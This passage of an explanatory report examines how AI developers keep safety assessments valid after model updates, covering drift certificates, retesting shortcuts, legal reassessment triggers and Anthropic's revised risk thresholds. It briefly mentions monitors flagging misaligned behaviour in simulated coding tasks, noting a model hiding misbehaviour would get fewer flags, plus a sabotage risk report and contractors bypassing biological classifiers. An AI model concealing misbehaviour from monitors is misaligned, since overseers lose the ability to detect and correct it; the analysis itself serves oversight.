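| Medical | Qwen, 7 billion weights | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Legal | Qwen, 7 billion weights | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| News rule | Qwen, 7 billion weights | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Medical | Llama, 8 billion weights | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal | Llama, 8 billion weights | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| News rule | Llama, 8 billion weights | 30.5% | 2.7% |

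At a 5% tolerance, none of the six updates in the table received a certificate with ordinary training, but all six did with a suitable anchoring strength. On questions held back until the end, 12 of 13 anchored updates from other training methods and model sizes also received one, after 350 to 1,850 inputs. With anchoring, the Qwen model lost part of its small improvement on medical questions.

The experiments also confirm that comparing directly with the original model gives a tighter bound on drift. Usama and Qadir applied four anchored updates in a row to each model. The four separate bounds on drift added up to 12.0% for Qwen and 17.6% for Llama. Direct comparison with the original lowered these bounds to 5.2% and 6.8%. The measured drift was 4.3% and 5.8%.

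The certificates are much less useful for an AI that writes long answers or acts on its own. Even without an update, processing the same chat requests in batches of a different size changed the substance of 11% to 21% of the answers. As a result, none of the updates could qualify for a certificate for open-ended chat, even at a 10% tolerance.

A 5% tolerance is also loose for safety. At ten million decisions a day, it allows 500,000 to change, and those may all be of the same kind. One anchored update to a Qwen model's factual knowledge changed 5.3% of decisions outside its envelope overall, but about 90% in a group of questions about related facts. A developer would therefore need a separate certificate for dangerous requests. Anchoring may not help there, since it made no measurable difference to how often the medical update changed a model's refusals.

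### Provably safe updates

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for proving in advance that a whole range of updates is acceptable. The method searches for a region around the current weights, called a locally invariant domain, in which every model meets a stated requirement, such as an error rate of at most 10% on an old task. If training produces weights outside the region, the developer moves them to the nearest point inside it.

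For example, the two-weight model from the discussion of fine-tuning, whose answer is a × b × x, starts with a = 1 and b = 1. Its answer to the input 1 must stay within 0.21 of the correct answer, 1. Any model with both weights between 0.9 and 1.1 meets this requirement, because its answer is between 0.81 and 1.21. If an update would set a = 1.4 and b = 1.05, the developer reduces a to 1.1 so that both weights are within that range. The answer is then 1.155, and the developer knows that the new version meets the requirement without testing it.

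The guarantee holds for any training data, including data an attacker chose, as long as the developer keeps the weights inside the region. The limit that Bakman and colleagues proved for black-box tests does not apply, because the method examines the weights and restricts how far they can move. To meet several requirements, the developer keeps the weights inside the overlap of all the regions. The permitted error does not accumulate over repeated updates, because the weights never leave that overlap.

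The proof applies only if the original model meets the requirement and the old task stays the same, so it would not have helped with the new authorization condition. Because the developer measures the requirement on a limited sample, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a statistical allowance, and the guarantee holds with a stated probability. The guarantee does not ensure that the model will learn the new task, because a region that contains only the original weights satisfies the definition but permits no update.

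They therefore look for the largest region they can prove safe. Finding the true maximum is intractable, so they search only simple shapes such as boxes, which exclude many harmless updates. In the two-weight model, for example, a = 2 and b = 0.5 gives exactly the right answer but lies outside the box.

This problem is worse in larger networks. If the answer were the product of 50 weights instead of two, the same tolerance would allow each weight to change by only about 0.4%. Real networks don't simply multiply their weights together, but worst-case bounds generally get looser as a calculation gets longer.

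The experiments covered handwritten digits, small photographs, hate-speech classification and adapting a model to several languages. The method performed at least as well as the usual techniques for preserving old abilities, which offer no such guarantee. But these tasks have simple measures of error. Nobody has a comparably precise requirement for "does not help with a cyberattack", so the method is more promising for a safety filter than for the frontier model behind it.

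### Full or targeted retesting

Without a usable certificate, a developer can repeat all or only some of its tests after an update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that full retesting is often impractical because it takes too much computing power or time, or the original data is no longer available. OpenAI took three shortcuts for its August update.

| Shortcut | OpenAI's reason | Strength of the reason |
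|---|---|---|
| Skipped one of three tests for the Critical level in biology | The other two were below their limits, and the majority decides | Strong, if the majority rule is sound |
| Ran the cyber tests on nearly finished checkpoints | No new training aimed at cyber abilities followed | Moderate, because other training can affect those abilities |
| Skipped the tests of AI self-improvement | The new model's general abilities were similar to those of the July version | Weak without a stated margin |

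The first follows from logic, because the third result could not have changed the verdict. The others depend on predicting what an update will affect, and Usama and Qadir found such predictions unreliable. They asked an AI model which inputs fell within an update's stated purpose and measured how similar each input was to the training data. Outside the envelope, neither method was much better than guessing at predicting which decisions would change. A developer that retests only the subject it trained on will miss most of the changes.

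Two other methods predicted changes better. For the medical and legal updates, the answers most likely to change were those where the old model had barely favored one answer over another. For most updates, a short trial run was the best predictor. A developer can use both methods to choose which tests to repeat, and add a random sample of the rest in case the predictions are wrong.

Broad comparisons on recorded work can also require few resources. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, Sol. The simulation covers far more situations than a set of hand-made tests, although a model better at hiding its misbehaviour would also receive fewer flags.

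Full retesting can fail a model that hasn't changed. If each of ten independent non-inferiority tests has an 80% chance of passing an unchanged model, the model passes all ten only 11% of the time. Some tests can also give different results when repeated on the same model. In OpenAI's simulated networks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 4% chance of success per attempt would pass 48% of the time, so two rounds of testing would disagree about half the time. In a scenario that involved getting past a firewall, four successive OpenAI models passed, failed, passed and failed. A developer should therefore plan larger follow-up tests in advance, rather than repeat a failed test until the model passes.

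Whether to skip a test depends on its price, the harm it could prevent, and how likely the update is to be dangerous. If a test costs $50,000 and would prevent $100 million of harm by catching a dangerous update, skipping it makes sense only if the chance that the update is dangerous is below one in 2,000. Few developers can be sure the chance is that low when the model was already close to its limit.

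Targeted retesting is reasonable for a small update to a model on the developer's own servers, if the original result left a wide margin before the threshold and the developer can withdraw the update quickly. It is a poor basis for deciding to publish weights. Even for small updates, the developer should regularly run the full set of tests to compare the current model with the version it originally assessed, and add new tests when the environment changes.

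## Rules for reassessment and revised thresholds

A developer that updates a model can decide for itself when to test it again. Laws and company policies are meant to settle the timing in advance by specifying an event after which an old assessment no longer counts.

| Trigger | When the old assessment lapses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | After a fixed period, such as six months | A large change soon after the assessment |
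| Compute | Once further training passes a set amount | Cheap changes, such as light fine-tuning or better tools |
| Measured capability | When a test shows a large enough rise | Weaker refusals, and abilities no test covers |
| Intended use | When someone offers the system for a new purpose | Changes in the model within the old purpose |
| Changes approved in advance | When a change falls outside the approved plan | Side effects the plan's tests don't measure |

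If the invented developer fine-tuned its model two months after the last full assessment, using a thousandth of the original compute, a six-month rule and most compute rules would leave the old finding in place, even though the new version would probably be over the threshold. When a customer's tools raised the score to 52%, nobody had trained the model or changed its purpose, so only a new test could reveal the problem.

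Shortening the interval between assessments can make each one less thorough. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required evaluations every three months. Its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) records that one round finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. The company extended the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed work. This was reasonable, because poor elicitation makes every score too low, but it also doubled the time a change could go unnoticed.

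A capability trigger depends on which older models the developer uses for comparison. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required an extra risk analysis when a newly released model was significantly more capable than those in the latest Risk Report, the company's account of its models' dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires comparison with every model whose risks the company has already publicly analysed. Each model with a published analysis can become the new reference, so a series of small improvements may never trigger the rule. Because Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, these improvements can accumulate for at most about six months before a full review.

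### The European rules

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with its own legal duties if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other. The company's duties as a provider cover only the modification. The guidelines are not binding, and they describe the criterion as indicative.

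Few modifications use close to one third of the original model's training compute, the threshold at which a customer becomes a provider. Compute grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training text. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and a customer fine-tunes it on 24 million, the customer uses about 0.00016% of the original compute. That is about 1/200,000 of the threshold, yet it can be more than enough to weaken the model's refusals. The criterion sensibly spares small companies from paperwork, but it is almost no indication of whether the modified model is still safe.

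Under the guidelines, further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider's duties continue. The code of practice details these duties for developers that sign it, who must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting its risks. Possible causes include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, and serious incidents. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model.

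For its most capable models, a developer must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model and its tools and permissions haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The first exemption applies even if attacks on the unchanged model have improved. The duty to act on reasonable grounds should cover those improved attacks, but only if the developer notices them. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models.

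The Act has a different rule for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined beforehand and documented in the initial assessment do not count as substantial. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants also becomes the provider of a high-risk system, no matter how little it trained the model.

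The EU has postponed these high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### California's rule

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and counts later fine-tuning towards that total. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

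The law does not define "substantially modified." Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. They can choose criteria that suit their models, such as a rise in measured capability, but they can also choose lenient ones, so if two developers made the same update, only one might have to report it.

The law also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. They don't have to show how their existing models would have fared under the old version.

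### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts:

1. The manufacturer describes each change it intends to make, such as retraining the software on images from a new brand of scanner. The changes must be specific enough to test and must keep the device within its intended use.
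2. It writes a protocol for each change. The protocol covers how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result against fixed acceptance criteria, and deliver the update to users.
3. It assesses the impact. This means comparing the device with and without each change, listing the benefits and risks, explaining how the protocol controls the risks, and considering what the changes could do in combination.

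The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Afterwards, the manufacturer can make a listed change without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and the update meets the criteria. If the update fails the criteria, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

The law behind these plans also limits drift. A manufacturer that seeks clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an older one must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version later changed under a plan. As in non-inferiority tests, a fixed reference stops small changes from adding up unnoticed.

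Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart, is an early example of a device with a predetermined change control plan for future modifications. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and singled out the manufacturer's use of such a plan in its 2021 action plan for AI in medical software. The device suits this approach because it performs one task, and experts can check whether the images are good enough for a diagnosis.

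### Why general-purpose models don't fit

A general-purpose model does not meet most of the conditions these plans need to work. It has no single intended use, so a manufacturer's promise to stay within its intended use would exclude almost nothing.

Its developer also can't reliably predict what a change will affect. After Usama and Qadir's narrow updates, most of the decisions that changed were outside the intended scope, so an impact assessment written before training would have missed them.

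The acceptance criteria are also a difficulty, because nobody can directly observe that a model is unable to help with a new kind of weapon in the way a cardiologist can judge an ultrasound image. No regulator with the FDA's powers reviews a frontier developer's plan before release, so the developer would be approving its own exemptions.

In 2024, Anthropic said it planned to retrain its misuse classifiers rapidly whenever someone found a new jailbreak, then validate and test them. A developer could write a plan for such updates that describes the change, sets a minimum detection rate on known and new attacks, and limits the rate of false alarms on harmless requests. Classifiers suit this approach because they have a narrow job and a measurable error rate, and the developer can restore the previous version if an update fails. Such a plan would help with safeguards that need updating every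 week, but changes to the underlying model would still need broader tests.

### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

An assessment can also become outdated when the developer redefines the threshold. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it described the original policy as based on if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

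Anthropic then published five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

| Version | Automated AI research | Advanced chemical or biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Fully automates entry-level AI research, with a higher level for dramatically faster scaling | Substantially helps the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compresses two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Significantly helps groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing; potential damage far beyond COVID-19 |
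| 3.4, July 2026 | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or doubles the pace of progress in a way likely to accelerate further | Replaces scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit; potential damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Version 3.0 also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will provide whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes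 it has that lead.

This argument supports changing the response to a threshold but not moving the threshold, because competition doesn't affect whether a model can replace a weapons expert. It does affect the downsides of a pause and how much harm the pause prevents.

Anthropic also says it changed the wording because readers of version 3.0 couldn't tell whether "two years of progress in one" meant faster overall progress or more productive researchers. Version 3.1 specifies faster overall progress. The difference is large, because doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double progress if computing power is the bottleneck.

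Version 3.4 dealt with a harder case, in which AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace but AI tools kept it constant. The tools have then made progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement and a constant trend may continue. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but the company would then depend on AI for half its progress without having crossed the threshold, and progress could jump if the causes of the slowdown disappeared.

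The baseline also changed. Version 3.0 used the average pace from 2018 to 2024, whereas version 3.4 requires doubling both the expected pace and the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. If that fastest pace was one and a half times the old average, a model would have to triple the old average instead of doubling it. Because growth compounds, if effective compute grew 9-fold in an average year, the old threshold would be 81-fold growth in a year (9²) and the new one 729-fold (9³).

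On February 10, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research then in force, but that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It replaced the threshold two weeks later, and the timing invites suspicion. In its defence, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold. The report covered much of what the policy would have required if it had.

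### Did the new wording change a verdict?

The change to the weapons threshold probably mattered more. The February wording based the threshold on whether a model could give significant help, and version 3.3 introduced a new threshold in May. The Next Web reports that, according to Anthropic's August Risk Report, the company's models may give relevant threat actors significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said the revision better matches the threat of concern.

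The revision made the threshold harder to meet by raising the required capability from helping experts to replacing them, but easier to meet by lowering the required damage from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it. A model that helps experts with a weapon far worse than COVID-19 might meet only the old definition, while one that replaces the experts needed for a weapon as bad as COVID-19 might meet only the new one. The reported uplift therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic's models had crossed the February threshold, but it does show that whether they had could depend on the wording.

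Mowshowitz finds the new research threshold harder to parse but acceptable. He accepts that the main scenario for weapons is a model replacing scarce experts, but worries that Anthropic now considers only that scenario. A model could, for example, make ten mediocre teams slightly better without replacing any leading specialist.

He thinks developers should be able to make thresholds more lenient, because otherwise they would avoid setting strict ones. But he thinks the evidence for a change should be much stronger than it is now, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold. Anthropic's history supports both points. In 2024 the company downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, after concluding that the level it first chose did not justify stronger safeguards. A company that could not correct such a mistake would waste effort on the wrong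 danger, but it should have to meet a higher standard of proof if it finds the mistake only as its models approach the threshold.

The same 2024 revision removed a rough guard band, the first policy's required sixfold buffer in effective compute between the tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer, and said the science was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be. That uncertainty was a reason to estimate the size roughly and err on the large side, but Anthropic instead asked for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the results.

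Neither version 3.0 nor 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a threshold for cyberattacks. Their tables cover two kinds of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Mowshowitz understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but considers the omission odd in practice. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence, and addresses legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. The omission makes Anthropic's findings hard to compare with OpenAI's, since a model like GPT-6 Astra could reach OpenAI's highest cyber level without crossing any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

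### A rating corrected after the fact

Anthropic's February Risk Report shows how a finding can be wrong from the start, even if neither the model nor the threshold changes. The gap in the company's bioweapon classifiers, which lasted until April 2026, affected its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web, the cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of flagged chats, so reviewers had nothing to look at.

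About 50,000 people had this access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. The gap was already open during the scheduled review for the February report, but reviewers missed it because they had not considered the platforms as a possible source of risk.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages for dangerous biological content.

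| Group of flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| From deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | A random 30 red-teaming transcripts |
| Others | 62 | All |
| Total | 1,197 | |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

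The red-teaming group deserves more attention than it got. Anthropic acknowledges that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have found work with one of its vendors, and a red-teaming job would have been enough. Dangerous questions would look like ordinary work in that job. If the 30 transcripts were a random sample of the 378 and none was concerning, up to 34 of the 378 could still be concerning, at 95% confidence. A few people could read the other 348 in a few days. The search also depends on how much dangerous content Sonnet 5 overlooked.

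Anthropic nevertheless corrected February's rating to "low". (Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a French news report, gives the new rating as "low but not negligible".) The correction makes sense even without evidence of misuse, because a risk rating covers what could have happened. Suppose the classifiers stop 95% of harmful attempts, and 1% of attempts go through the unprotected platforms. The share that gets through is

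0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 100% = 5.95%

instead of 5%. If 10% of attempts took the unprotected route, the share would be 14.5%, almost three times what the developer believed. A small gap can undo much of the benefit of a good filter if attackers know where it is.

The discovery also lowers confidence in findings that Anthropic did not correct, because the company says it now thinks other, similar problems are more likely. A second failure on the same platforms supports this. A few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

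Publishing a correction to an old rating takes some courage, since a company can avoid admitting errors by never rechecking its ratings. Anthropic's policy encourages such corrections by requiring each Risk Report to cover departures from earlier safeguards and how they affected overall risk.

### What a revision should record

Suppose the invented developer moves its threshold from 50% to 60% at the same time as it introduces the fine-tuned version. The corrected estimate of the model's ability was 48% before the update and is 52% after it. The distance to the threshold has grown from 2 points to 8, so the developer could truthfully announce that its model is further below the threshold than before. But

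change in distance = change in threshold − change in ability = 10 − 4 = 6 points

The whole improvement comes from the new threshold, but the model itself has become more dangerous. The following chances of each version being over each threshold show this, assuming a standard uncertainty of 6.5 points:

| | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 38% | 3% |
| Fine-tuned version | 62% | 11% |

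A reader who sees only the two published results would think the chance had fallen from 38% to 11%. Within either column, it rises.

A developer that revises a threshold should therefore publish whether its current models meet the old version as well as the new one. It can do this even when the threshold is defined in words rather than numbers. For example, Anthropic could state whether its models met the February definition of advanced weapons capability, or say that it can't tell. Its policy requires a changelog and a discussion of the relevant thresholds, but doesn't require it to also judge its models under the old wording.

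To make that second verdict possible, the developer has to keep the individual test results, the test version, the elicitation method and the estimated uncertainty, because "below the threshold" can't be recalculated on its own. The record should also list the safeguards and access points the finding relied on, with evidence that the safeguards were running at each access point. Such a list would have given someone at Anthropic a reason to check the contractor platforms in February.

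When a developer revises a threshold, it should state whether the reason is new evidence about harm, difficulty in measuring, or pressure from competitors. New evidence may justify a higher threshold. If the threshold is only hard to measure, a better test or a wider guard band is the more natural remedy. The developer should also record what it must do when the threshold is crossed, because a revision can change this too. When Anthropic moved from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it weakened the consequences as well as changing the definitions.

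When a developer corrects an old finding, it should keep the original rating beside the new one and state the period affected, the date the error was discovered and any release decisions that relied on it. METR (2026) does something similar with its review of Anthropic's February report. It keeps both the original and the updated review online, each with an appendix on the differences.

Assessing models under both the old and new definitions would become tedious if a developer revised its policy every month, as Anthropic nearly did in the spring of 2026. The developer could limit the work by applying the old wording only to models it had already assessed or was about to release, and only until the next full report. This would also remove most of the advantage of moving a threshold just before a model crosses it, because the developer would still have to assess that model against the old threshold.
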